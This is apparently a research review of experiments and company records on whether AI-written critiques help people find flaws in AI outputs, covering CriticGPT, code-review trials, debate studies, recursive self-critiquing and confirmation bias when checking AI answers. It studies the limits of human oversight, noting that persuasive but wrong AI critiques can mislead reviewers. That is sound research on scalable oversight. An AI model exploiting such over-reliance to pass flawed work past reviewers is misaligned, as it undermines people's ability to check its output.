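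The medical experts first judged a section on their own and then saw the comments from annotators and GPT-5. Some who had seen no error at first changed their minds. The comments may have helped them notice real errors or may just have been persuasive, and Cecil and Freedman warn that a compelling but incorrect comment could have undue influence. They did not compare how long people took with and without comments.

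A controlled experiment without a time limit found no gain in speed or accuracy from using ChatGPT. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, asked 34 computer engineering students to inspect specifications for two video games. Each specification had about 40 requirements, and about half contained a problem such as vague wording or a contradiction. The students inspected one document alone and the other with ChatGPT, a week apart. With ChatGPT they took about as long, and their F1 scores for detecting problems, which combine recall and precision, were about 8% lower. The uncertainty ranges for the two conditions overlap, so it is less certain that ChatGPT lowered scores than that it failed to save time.

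The form of assistance may explain why this result differs from the one in 2022. OpenAI's evaluators received a finished list of critiques, while the students had to decide when to consult ChatGPT, what to ask and what to make of the reply. The students were also novices. Those who began with ChatGPT improved by about 7% by the second session, compared with 12% for those who began without it. Broccia and colleagues take this as a sign that early use of the AI slowed learning, but with only two sessions per student, the effect of the AI is hard to separate from that of practice. The students used models from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families in May 2025, so the experiment doesn't show what current models can do.

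When a study fixes how long people work, it can measure whether assistance helps them find more flaws or identify flaws more accurately, but not whether it saves time. *ExCritique* (2026) tested a visual interface that helps people look for patterns of problems in AI-generated explanations. In ten minutes, participants flagged an average of 2.44 potential issues with it, compared with 1.69 with a simpler tool. They did not examine significantly more examples, so they seem to have chosen more revealing ones. The researchers predict that the gap would widen with more time, but they did not test this. Unlike a tool that supplies written critiques, the interface only organises the material.

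The performance of AI alone has changed more than anything else since 2022. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, gave 300 radiology reports with known errors to three radiologists and to the language model Qwen3. The radiologists identified and correctly classified 45% to 67% of the errors, taking about a minute per report. Qwen3 did so for 96% in under six seconds. Across the full set of 95,582 reports, 90% of those Qwen3 flagged contained an error.

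Qwen3 flagged about 4,900 of the 95,582 reports. If each took about a minute, a radiologist could check those in about 81 hours, whereas reading all the reports would take almost 1,600. Checking only the flagged reports would save time and probably catch more errors too, but Wang and colleagues did not test radiologists who had the model's help. This approach also works only if the AI misses few errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), the best single model, GPT-5.5, caught only 71 of 100 errors planted in papers.

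Scientific peer review would be a natural place to test whether critiques help experts find flaws, but the largest recent trial did not test this. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned reviewers at a major machine learning conference to a ban on language models or to a policy that allowed limited use. Even the permissive policy forbade reviewers to ask a model about a paper's weaknesses, though 36.5% of the reviewers under that policy admitted to some forbidden use.

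A smaller planned trial would include the comparison missing in 2022. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) outlines a pilot with 50 students from one laboratory. Each student will first submit a review that they cannot change later. Some will then receive AI feedback, while the others continue unaided for the same length of time. The researchers plan to count the major problems each group finds, the false alarms, and the correct judgements that students replace with wrong ones because of the feedback.

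## Code review with AI comments: experiments and company records

Programmers check one another's work every day, so researchers can study code review both in experiments and in company records. A developer who wants to change a program usually submits a pull request, a set of proposed edits. A colleague reads the edits, comments on any problems and decides whether to accept them. AI critiques of code are usually comments attached to particular lines.

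### More thorough critiques, but no comparison of times

OpenAI followed its 2022 experiment on summaries with one on code. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a model called CriticGPT to criticise Python programs written by ChatGPT. One example task asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's solution checked whether the file's location began with those characters. CriticGPT flagged that a user could get round this check by giving another folder a name such as "/safedir2". It also flagged a much less serious problem, that the function could open files only for reading.

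The evaluators were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, with a median of five years' experience in Python. They could run the code and check manuals, and they took a median of about 50 minutes to write each critique. This is a long time for such short programs, since the average answer in the training data was 300 to 400 tokens, or a few dozen lines.

Assisted contractors started from a draft containing CriticGPT's comments. They often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own. Other contractors then compared the finished critiques without knowing who or what had written them. For bugs that an earlier rater had noticed in ChatGPT's work, they preferred the assisted critique to the unassisted one 60.4% of the time, counting a tie as half. The standard error is about 2.4 percentage points, so the preference is very unlikely to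 be due to chance.

Assisted critiques were also less likely to leave out a clear and severe problem. But they contained more invented bugs and trivial complaints than critiques by unassisted people, and CriticGPT alone produced the most. Assistance therefore improved something close to recall but reduced something close to precision.

Compared with CriticGPT alone, the contractors who used it mainly helped by removing bad comments, which made the critiques more reliable but not more comprehensive. Raters preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to unassisted human ones 62.8% of the time and preferred the assisted contractors' critiques 60.4% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant.

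OpenAI could also adjust the balance between caught bugs and false complaints without people. The researchers had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques for each program. They chose the one with the highest total of a reward model's score and a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer critiques, which caught more bugs but included more false complaints. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's draft balanced the two better than CriticGPT alone did at any setting of the bonus. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training a model.

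The experiment is evidence that AI assistance improves critiques, but the paper doesn't compare how long assisted and unassisted contractors took. Assistance could have made them faster or slower. An AI draft saves typing, but checking an invented bug in an unfamiliar library may take longer than writing a comment.

In a harder test, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs, and both ChatGPT and CriticGPT caught far more of them than a second contractor did. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: people wrote fewer comments, they lacked knowledge of particular subjects such as certain Python libraries, and some bugs were very hard to spot. More time or effort might fix the first problem, and perhaps the second if the contractor consulted a manual.

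The contractors also spent about eight times as long on each item as the evaluators in the 2022 experiment, so haste is a less convincing explanation for what they missed. This somewhat strengthens the case that critiques raise the accuracy evaluators can reach. The evidence is still indirect because, as in 2022, nobody made the unassisted group keep working.

McAleese and colleagues assume that people who catch more bugs will also give better ratings for training. They did not test this in the main experiment, and critiques did not significantly help contractors pick the correct one of two programs within a time limit.

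### A second look at "flawless" answers

CriticGPT also found problems in answers that people had already approved. The researchers had it criticise a large number of answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not about code. Whenever it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer again with the critique in view. In 24% of these cases, the contractor agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of the "flawless" answers.

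These figures do not establish that critiques made people four times as likely to notice a serious problem. The 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, while the 6% comes from a check that did not select answers this way. Suppose there are 1,000 supposedly flawless answers, and an unassisted second reader would mark down 60 of them. If CriticGPT flags 250 answers, including all 60, the same reader would mark down 24% of the flagged answers without seeing any critiques.

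In that extreme case, CriticGPT would only have identified which answers deserved a second look. This would save time, since the second reader could skip 750 answers without missing anything they would have caught, but it wouldn't make any single judgement more accurate. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed to give the same flagged answers to people with and without the critiques.

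The contractors may also have lowered some ratings because a critique was persuasive, even if the answer was fine. Nobody independently checked which ratings were right. The result is good evidence that CriticGPT can point out problems that people miss on a first reading, but the ratio of 24 to 6 does not measure how much the critiques helped.

### A complete list of flaws that saved no time

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured how long developers took and which flaws they found. The 29 participants, 28 of whom were working as professional developers at the time, carried out 72 reviews of small programs such as a to-do list and a game of tic-tac-toe. The researchers had planted 48 issues across twelve programs, six in Java and six in Python. Most, such as duplicated passages or misleading documentation, made the code harder to maintain.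 Others made it give wrong results. For example, one program converted numbers to hexadecimal using base 8 instead of base 16.

The developers did a third of the reviews without help. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (running GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a list of every planted issue and nothing else. The researchers wrote this list, had ChatGPT reword it, and told the developers that an AI had produced it. In both assisted conditions, developers could edit or delete the comments and add their own.

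| | No help | ChatGPT review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time (median), minutes | 42 (37) | 56 (42) | 57 (50) |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | nearly all |
| Issues in the supplied review (mean) | none | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Supplied issues kept (mean) | none | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Issues in the final review (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

Developers who started from ChatGPT's review reported more issues in total but found no more of the planted ones. The additional issues from ChatGPT were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and these issues averaged 1.6, compared with 2.2 for the planted ones. The final reviews also grew from an average of 16 sentences to 28, so the code's author would have more to read.

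ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average, yet assisted developers found no more than unassisted ones. If they had searched as thoroughly as they did without help, and their finds had been unrelated to ChatGPT's, their reviews would have included about 70% of the issues. Some overlap is likely, since both will find the easy issues, but the shortfall suggests that the developers searched less. The table supports this, since subtracting the issues they kept from ChatGPT leaves 4.7 of their own per review, compared with 7.7 when they worked alone.

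The supplied comments also affected where developers looked. In the 24 unassisted reviews, they commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 when they started from ChatGPT's review and 407 when they started from the complete list. Reviewers who started from the same comments tended to discuss the same places, so a company that assigns two reviewers to each change might gain less from the second if both start from the same AI review. Tufano and colleagues recommend showing the AI's comments only after reviewers have submitted their own, which would not save time but could help them find more issues.

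The complete list shows what might happen if AI critiques were perfect. The high recall is partly built into the design, because anyone who kept the whole list would find every planted issue. The experiment could still test whether developers would accept correct critiques and how long they would spend on them. Developers kept almost all of the critiques, but their reviews took no less time than unassisted ones. False alarms can't explain the lack of time savings, since the list had none.

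Tufano and colleagues think the developers needed time to understand the comments and check them against the code. With the complete list, they spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes when they wrote a review from scratch. That accounts for only five of the fifteen extra minutes. Like the evaluators who listed flaws in summaries, the developers also had no natural stopping point. They kept searching, and their final reviews contained an average of 5.6 issues that were not on the list.

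The extra fifteen minutes are too few to explain the difference in recall. Unassisted developers found about half the planted issues in 42 minutes. If they had kept finding them at the same average rate, they would have reached about 68% after 57 minutes, still far below the recall of developers who had the complete list. This estimate is too high, because people usually find the easy issues first.

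A correct and complete critique therefore helps developers find a larger share of the issues in the same time, but the experiment does not show that it helps them find issues they could not eventually find without it. In 12 of the 48 reviews without the complete list, developers found every planted issue. Some of these programs may have contained only one or two issues, but the issues were not beyond human ability in general. With enough time or colleagues, the other developers might have found most of them too.

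The evidence on time is weaker. None of the differences in time was statistically significant, but the experiment was small. The researchers excluded 13 of the 72 timings as clear measurement errors, which left 19 or 20 in each condition. Groups of that size give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations. Assuming a standard deviation of 30 minutes, that is about 27 minutes, or almost two thirds of the average unassisted review time. The experiment could easily have missed a ten-minute saving. A large saving is unlikely, because the assisted averages were higher than the unassisted average.

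ChatGPT's reviews have probably improved since this experiment. If a current model lists more of the serious issues, reviewers who use it should find more of them too, as participants did when given the complete list. The results with that list give no reason to expect reviewers to finish sooner, at least if they are responsible for finding everything.

### Trials with working reviewers

Newer experiments of this kind are scarce. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of how reviewers judge AI-written pull requests, still lists controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias (over-reliance on a machine's suggestions) as future work. Companies have run trials on their own staff, but these measured speed and not how many bugs the reviewers found.

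*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) reports two randomised trials at Meta in late 2024 that measured how long reviewers spent looking at each change. When a human reviewer wrote a comment, a model drafted a fix that the code's author could accept with a click, but the AI did not criticise the code itself. In the first trial, reviewers could also see these drafts, and they spent about 6% longer on each change (the paper gives both 5.5% and 6.7%). Engineers said they felt compelled to read and check the drafts before approving the change.

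In the second trial, Meta hid the drafts from reviewers unless they chose to open them. The increase in viewing time fell to 1.2%, which was not statistically significant, and authors accepted the drafts about as often as before. The delay in the first trial was small, but it shows that AI text can take up a reviewer's time even when it is meant for someone else. An AI critique, which reviewers are supposed to read, has to save at least as much time as it takes to check.

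A trial at the healthcare company TATA 1mg seems to show a much larger saving. *DeputyDev* (Khare, Saini and colleagues, 2025) compared 721 pull requests over a month in 2024. The company's AI tool commented on one group of pull requests but not on two control groups. The median review time was about 25 minutes with the tool, compared with 46 and 47 minutes in the control groups. The similar times in the two control groups make it less likely that the difference is due to chance.

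The average times are far less convincing: 198 hours with the tool, and 240 and 278 hours in the two control groups without it. Reading a change of about 80 lines doesn't take 200 hours, so these figures must include waiting. The control groups also differ by 39 hours even though the company treated them alike, and the group with the tool was only 42 hours faster than the faster control group. For changes of 51 to 100 lines, the group with the tool was 34% slower than one control group and 15% faster than the other.

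Khare and colleagues suggest that the tool helped because developers got feedback immediately instead of waiting for a colleague. If so, the changes may have been in better condition when human reviewers opened them. But reviewers may also have approved changes sooner because they assumed the tool had checked them. The trial did not measure missed bugs, so its results fit both explanations. These three company trials all used models from 2024. TATA 1mg also sells its tool to other companies.

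### Why closure times and accepted comments can mislead

Records from ordinary use cover more reviews than experiments do, but they seldom contain the two quantities that matter, the reviewer's time and the number of bugs missed. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied a GPT-4 review bot at Beko, a home appliance maker. Developers marked 73.8% of 1,408 of the bot's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. At the same time, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Neither figure establishes that the bot made reviews better or slower.

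Closure time runs from the opening of a pull request until someone accepts or abandons it, so it includes nights, meetings and the time the developer spends on corrections. If a developer submits a change at five in the afternoon and a colleague approves it the next morning after reading for ten minutes, the closure time is about sixteen hours. If a bot finds a real bug that takes the developer two hours to fix, and the colleague then needs only five minutes to read the corrected version, closure time rises by two hours even though the reviewer's time is halved.

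Beko's rules may also have caused some of the delay. From May 2024, pull request authors had to say how they had dealt with each comment before closing the request. The bot left an average of 3.65 comments on each request, compared with about 0.3 from human reviewers.

The results also differed between the three projects.

| | Closure time before | Closure time after | Human comments before | Human comments after |
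|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 | 0.28 |

In Project 2, closure time fell by almost half, and human reviewers wrote nearly 80% fewer comments per pull request. Code authors may have already fixed the problems that colleagues used to point out, or the colleagues may have stopped looking. One developer told the researchers that reviewers might ignore other issues, assuming the bot would have mentioned them. The records can't show which explanation is right, and there was no comparison group without the bot. The combined average also depends on how many pull requests came from each project, since those in Project 3 took much longer than the rest.

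The share of accepted comments has a different weakness, because it doesn't account for bugs the bot missed. It is closest to precision, since it shows how many of the bot's comments someone considered worth acting on. A bot that pointed out only misspelt variable names could have all its comments accepted and miss every security hole.

Acceptance is an imperfect measure even of precision. A developer may make a harmless change because that is quicker than explaining why it is unnecessary, and Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that some developers may have chosen the wrong label. Developers marked 55% of comments as resolved in Project 1 and 90% in Project 3, although both projects used the same bot. The difference may reflect the code, the habits of the two teams or both.

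In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers kept about four in five of the issues ChatGPT raised, a higher share than at Beko, but found no more of the planted issues than when they reviewed alone. A company that had only the acceptance figures would have thought the tool was a success.

Accepted suggestions can also cause problems later. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analyses 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects. When developers adopted a suggestion from an AI agent, the code grew more in size and complexity than when they adopted one from a person. The AI suggestions were not necessarily wrong, since adding a missing safety check also makes a program longer. But longer and more complex code is usually harder for the next person to review.

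### When there is too much code to review

AI tools that write code can create more reviewing work than AI critiques save. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

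The company coped mainly by relying on AI reviews. The share of pull requests that received one rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from 39% to 21%. The company also began to approve some changes automatically after an AI review, with no human evaluator involved, so the AI-alone baseline became its actual practice for those changes.

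This saved human time because people skipped some reviews and did others less thoroughly, which is different from reaching the same judgement sooner. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month before and after the change, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. If AI comments had made careful reviewing much faster, one might expect people with so much to review to do more of it. However, they were also producing more code, which may have taken up any time they saved. An approval without a comment can also follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong.

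The company's records show no sudden loss of quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly. After submitting an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. warn that these measures miss many defects and provide little evidence of whether the code will be easy to maintain. The AI reviews may have caught what people would have caught, human reviewers may seldom have prevented the kind of failure that leads a company to undo a change, or the damage may take longer to appear.

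AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer than others to get from the first human review to completion, after adjusting for author, month and size. This is sometimes relevant to claims that AI slows reviewers down, but it concerns AI-written code, not AI critiques. The 20% figure is also based on elapsed time, so it has the same weakness as the Beko figures.

Developers tend to believe that AI both saves time and improves quality. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 68% thought AI had made their reviewing faster and 11% slower. For quality, 78% saw an improvement and 4% a decline.

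Yet people who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the number of pull requests than those who did not, possibly because the people with the most to review were the most likely to try it. Of the people who described how they responded to AI comments on changes they were reviewing, 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid or relevant.

The survey also asked reviewers how often they were less thorough than they wanted to be, compared with the time before AI-written code. Forty-seven percent said more often and 19% said less often. This does not necessarily contradict the reported improvement in quality, because an AI comment can improve a hurried review without making it as good as a careful one. However, reviewers have some idea of how long a review took but may never learn about a bug they missed, so their answers are weaker evidence of improved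 accuracy than of saved time.

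## Picking the correct answer under a time limit

A code reviewer can miss a bug that nobody ever finds, so companies rarely know how accurate their reviewers are. Multiple-choice experiments avoid this problem because each question has one correct answer, which the experimenter knows. Many also limit the time per question, so a critique that only saves time can raise accuracy too.

### One working program out of two

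In an appendix to their paper on CriticGPT, McAleese and colleagues report giving contractors 20 minutes to decide which of two ChatGPT solutions to a problem was correct, without running the code. The problems were like those in programming contests, and one solution had passed the automatic tests while the other had failed. Contractors chose correctly slightly more often when they had an AI critique of each solution, but the difference was not statistically significant.

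Twenty minutes is short for this task. Contractors in the main CriticGPT experiment, who could run the code, took about 50 minutes per program. If the 20-minute limit stopped many evaluators before they had finished, the result is evidence against both time savings and improved accuracy, since critiques that only sped up their work should also have led to more correct choices.

McAleese and colleagues think the critiques were too weak. They needed difficult problems to make the choice hard for people. ChatGPT seldom solved these problems, so they had to generate many solutions before one passed. The critic, an early model about the size of GPT-4, had one attempt at critiquing each solution and could not spot the bugs, so its critiques could neither save time nor correct a wrong choice.

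McAleese and colleagues did not study whether more computing power would have helped the critic. Contractors did much worse on harder problems, which left plenty of room for improvement, and the researchers thought a capable enough critic could show a benefit on the same test. AI models have become far better at programming since 2024, so the result is weak evidence about the critiques a current model would write.

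### Arguments for both answers

If the AI may be wrong, an evaluator can also consider the case for each answer. Debate, a proposed form of scalable oversight, is based on this idea. Two AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person decides between them. An argument for one answer works much like a critique of the other.

*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this idea with human writers in place of the AI. The questions were mostly about science fiction stories of around 5,000 words, and each had one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. For one question, readers had to decide whether an alien ship that wants to deliver its passengers unharmed is taking them to its masters or to bounty hunters. The writer assigned to defend the wrong answer argued that bounty hunters typically want their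 captives undamaged.

The researchers recruited 194 online workers as evaluators. After reading the question, each had up to 90 seconds with the story. In some conditions they also saw quotations that the writers had picked as evidence, and could click on one to jump to its place in the story.

| Material shown | Accuracy | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 68.0% | 69 seconds |
| Story and quotations | 73.3% | 54 seconds |
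| Story, quotations and arguments | 71.7% | 57 seconds |

The times cover all questions. The accuracy figures cover only the half or so whose wrong answer had tempted both hurried and careful readers, but the three conditions ranked the same on the rest. Quotations made people faster and more accurate, as one would expect if they point to the right place. The arguments brought no further improvement. In a survey afterwards, nearly a quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments and ignored them.

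Changing the time limit made almost no difference to accuracy, although people may have had too little time to read. Two arguments of the maximum length, with the usual number of full-length quotations, come to roughly 370 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute takes the whole 90 seconds and leaves no time for the story. Several workers in a pilot had complained about the lack of time, so the researchers tried limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds. The small gains from longer limits were largest among people who saw only the story.

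Accuracy had almost certainly not reached its ceiling, even though it stayed flat while the time limit doubled. Reading a 5,000-word story takes about 20 minutes, and people who read the text do well. When the researchers selected evaluators for the pilot, 77 of 140 applicants scored above 85% on 15 questions about a 3,500-word passage, with four options per question instead of two.

Accuracy on this task therefore probably rises while people search the story for key words, levels off once that stops helping, and rises again if they have time to read the story properly. The standard equation has only one rise, so anyone who fitted it to results from 60 to 120 seconds would estimate an accuracy ceiling that is far too low.

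Workers also had little reason to use a longer time limit. Most of those in the main experiment answered before their 90 seconds were up. They earned 15 cents per question and 40 more if they were right, so at 70% accuracy they averaged 43 cents per question. Working longer to raise accuracy by five percentage points would have earned them only two cents more per question, and they could earn much more by moving on to the next one.

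A follow-up experiment by Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, removed most of the time pressure and added a second round in which each side attacked the other's argument. The researchers hired 32 freelancers, kept the more accurate half, and allowed five minutes per judgement. That was enough for most of these people, who in the pilot had typically needed 73 seconds for the first arguments and quotations, and about two minutes once they could open the story.

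Arguments still did not help. Evaluators who saw only the story and quotations answered 74.8% of questions correctly and 17.1% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. With arguments, they got 72.8% right and 20.4% wrong. Counter-arguments changed these figures by less than one percentage point. When the researchers increased the penalty for wrong answers, evaluators abstained more often, but arguments again made no significant difference. So a shortage of reading time is a poor explanation for the first result.

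### Critiques written by people, and the work behind them

The best data on both time and accuracy come from Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*. They recruited 32 Chinese graduates, most of whom had worked full-time labelling data, and gave them 64 multiple-choice questions from each of five tests. The tests covered English reading, school mathematics, Chinese reading, civil service entrance questions and puzzles with figures.

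Some people answered a question alone and explained their reasoning. Others saw two of these answers, wrote a critique comparing them, and gave their own verdict. Another person then saw both answers and two of these critiques before giving a verdict. These critiques offer more help than a comment on one flaw, because the writer also says which answer they believe is correct.

People had an average of 20 minutes per question. The researchers set deadlines for whole batches, so people could spend longer on one question and less on another. They could not consult outside sources.

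In mathematics, people were 66.3% accurate working alone and 90.6% accurate with two answers and two critiques. On the civil service questions, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 85.9%. But each assisted verdict took the work of five people: two answered, two wrote critiques, and one decided. Wen and colleagues therefore also made a matched-effort comparison, in which the conditions being compared use the same total amount of human work. The last three columns below each represent five pieces of work.

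| Test | One person alone | Majority of five people working alone | Majority of three people who each saw two answers | One person who saw two answers and two critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49.1% | 55.8% | 60.8% | 60.9% |
| School mathematics | 66.3% | 81.8% | 86.6% | 90.6% |
| Chinese reading | 71.6% | 79.7% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| Figure puzzles | 65.0% | 78.1% | 77.1% | 79.7% |
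| Civil service | 69.7% | 83.6% | 84.9% | 85.9% |

Most of the improvement disappears when the comparison is with a majority of five people working alone instead of with one person. The gain falls from 24 percentage points to 9 in mathematics, and from 16 to about 2 on the civil service questions. Averaged over the five tests, the gain is 16 points over one person, 4.5 over the majority of five, and 1.6 over the majority of three people who had seen two answers.

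The last of these comparisons is the most informative because it covers what to do once two people have answered. An organisation could have two people write critiques and a third read everything and decide, or take a vote among three independent verdicts. The two methods did equally well on both reading tests. Critiques had their largest advantage, 4 points, in mathematics, perhaps because a reader can check correct working that they would not have found themselves.

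Wen and colleagues count every answer, critique and verdict as the same amount of work, and the recorded times roughly support this. On the Chinese reading test, two answers, two critiques and a final verdict took 74 minutes on average, while two answers and three critiques took 77 and five answers took 89. On the other tests, the time for the critique method was within 7% of the time for five answers.

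The samples are also small. Every score in the last column corresponds to a whole number of questions out of 64, which suggests one assisted judgement per question. The 2.4-point advantage on the civil service test is about one and a half questions, and the 8.8-point advantage in mathematics is fewer than six. The assisted scores have standard errors of four to six points. All five results favour critiques over a majority of people working alone, which would be unlikely if critiques had no effect, but the average advantage over the other vote is only 1.6 points, or about five questions in 320.

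Voting also helped much less in English than in mathematics, probably because few of these people had passed the English exam. In a further round, Wen and colleagues had someone read two critiques of the critiques as well. This person scored 67.2% in English, compared with about 63% for the best majority vote that used the same amount of work. The gain was larger than with critiques alone, but it amounts to only two or three questions.

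The critiques look much better from the final evaluator's point of view. People who saw two answers and two critiques were more accurate on all five tests than people who saw only the two answers, and faster on four. In Chinese reading, accuracy rose from 78.7% to 84.4% while the average time fell from 13.9 minutes to 10.3. Greater caution can't explain the higher accuracy where evaluators also took less time. Nor did evaluators simply follow the majority of the four verdicts they saw, since they were three to nine points more accurate than a rule that did.

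The critiques therefore made the person who received them both faster and more accurate, but writing them took about as much human time as they were worth. If an AI could write equally good critiques, people wouldn't have to spend that time.

### Critiques written by AI

Wen and colleagues tested this with the same people and harder questions. They used the last two multiple-choice questions, which are the most difficult, from school mathematics exams, and reading questions from a test for English majors. Working alone, people got 43.8% right in mathematics and 34.4% in English, compared with 25% expected from guessing among four options. Two versions of the language model Qwen2.5, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters, then supplied the answers and critiques.

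Comparing people who saw two AI answers with people who also saw two AI critiques isolates the effect of the critiques. The last column shows how often the model's own verdict was correct when it saw the same answers and critiques.

| Test and model | AI answers only | AI answers and critiques | AI alone, same material |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, smaller model | 59.4% in 17.6 min | 67.2% in 18.1 min | 64.8% |
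| English, larger model | 67.2% in 16.6 min | 64.1% in 15.5 min | 68.0% |
| Mathematics, smaller model | 53.1% in 22.9 min | 56.3% in 23.9 min | 50.8% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 68.8% in 25.4 min | 70.3% in 21.3 min | 64.1% |

The percentages again fit one judgement on each of 64 questions, so the accuracy gain in the first row, which took an extra half a minute, is five questions. In the other rows, critiques changed the number of correct answers by minus two, plus two and plus one. Altogether, people answered 159 of 256 questions correctly without critiques and 165 with them, a difference of 2.3 percentage points. The standard error is about four points if we treat the two sets of judgements as independent. The experiment is too small to tell whether AI critiques helped a little, did nothing or did slight harm.

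The AI-alone baseline makes the result even less impressive. Wen and colleagues compare people's accuracy with the model's accuracy before it had seen the critiques that people saw. People who read the smaller model's mathematics critiques beat that baseline by 8.6 points, but their lead shrinks to 5.5 points when the model has the same material. Across all four rows combined, people answered only six or seven more questions correctly than the model out of 256, and they did worse than the model when they read the larger model's English critiques.

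The AI's answers made far more difference than its critiques. In English, people went from 34.4% alone to 59.4% with the smaller model's answers and 67.2% with the larger model's, and took five or six minutes less. The answers probably made people more accurate than extra time would have. People working alone spent 22 minutes per question and could not look up words, so rereading the passage would hardly have doubled their score. But the larger model alone got 65.6% right, only one question fewer than people got with its answers.

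There is weak evidence that AI critiques save time. Averaged over the four rows, people took 20.6 minutes with answers only and 19.7 with critiques. When they also saw the model's critiques of its critiques, they took 18.2 minutes and got 164 questions right, almost the same number as before. But the drop from 19.7 to 18.2 minutes came entirely from one test, mathematics with the smaller model, where the average time fell by more than seven minutes. Without a measure of how much times varied between people, that could easily be chance.

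### When more research strengthens a wrong answer

Twenty minutes of work can also make an evaluator more certain of a mistake. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes and to give it more weight. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studies how this tendency affects people who check AI answers.

In the larger experiment, 106 freelancers each judged 48 questions with two possible answers. The topics were contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and explanation, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers told them that the AI was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions.

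Half of the participants also received a list of points to look up, written by GPT-4. For a Lojban question, for example, the list might suggest checking the dictionary meaning of the one word that differed between two translations. Like a critique, such a list directs attention to places where the answer might be wrong. Participants with the list got 73% of the questions right, compared with 74% for those without it. Experts who reviewed the suggestions thought only about 40% were likely to guide a non-expert's research productively, so the quality of the advice may partly explain why accuracy did not improve.

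Participants gave the probability that each answer was correct before and after their research. The research helped overall, roughly doubling the odds that participants without the list gave to the correct answer. But on the quarter of questions that GPT-4 got wrong, spending time on research made people more confident in its answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants became more confident whenever they found support for any of GPT-4's claims, even if those claims did not settle the question.

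Better incentives did not solve this. The researchers offered the second group of recruits $15 for each correct answer and let them work for more than 20 minutes, but few worked that long. The group scored 74% without the list and 75% with it.

Ten other people answered the same questions with web search and no AI. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more. The best two reached 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, while the worst two scored 50% and 58.3%. Seeing the AI's answers seems to have moved people's scores towards its own 75%, which would help weak researchers and hold back strong ones. This explanation is tentative, because the search-only group was very small and its members were not randomly assigned. But some people with a search engine scored well above 75%, so the assisted group had not reached the limit of what people could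 do on these questions.

Arguments for both sides had more encouraging results in a smaller task. Recchia and colleagues had 192 people chat with an older OpenAI model about four questions each, for about seven minutes per question. Accuracy rose from 55% before the chat to 71% after it, still below the model's own 75%. Half of the participants first read an AI argument for each answer. They were not significantly more accurate overall, at 73% compared with 69% for the other half, but they did better on the questions the model got wrong. The researchers had not planned this last analysis, so it needs repeating.

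Recchia and colleagues also re-examined Anthropic's 2022 experiment on scalable oversight, in which people who chatted with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages were less likely to be right. Longer conversations may have misled them, or they may just have talked for longer about harder questions. Either way, careful checking may have contributed little to the experiment's success. People could have beaten the model by answering what they knew and accepting its answer on everything else. That strategy works less well as models surpass their users' knowledge.

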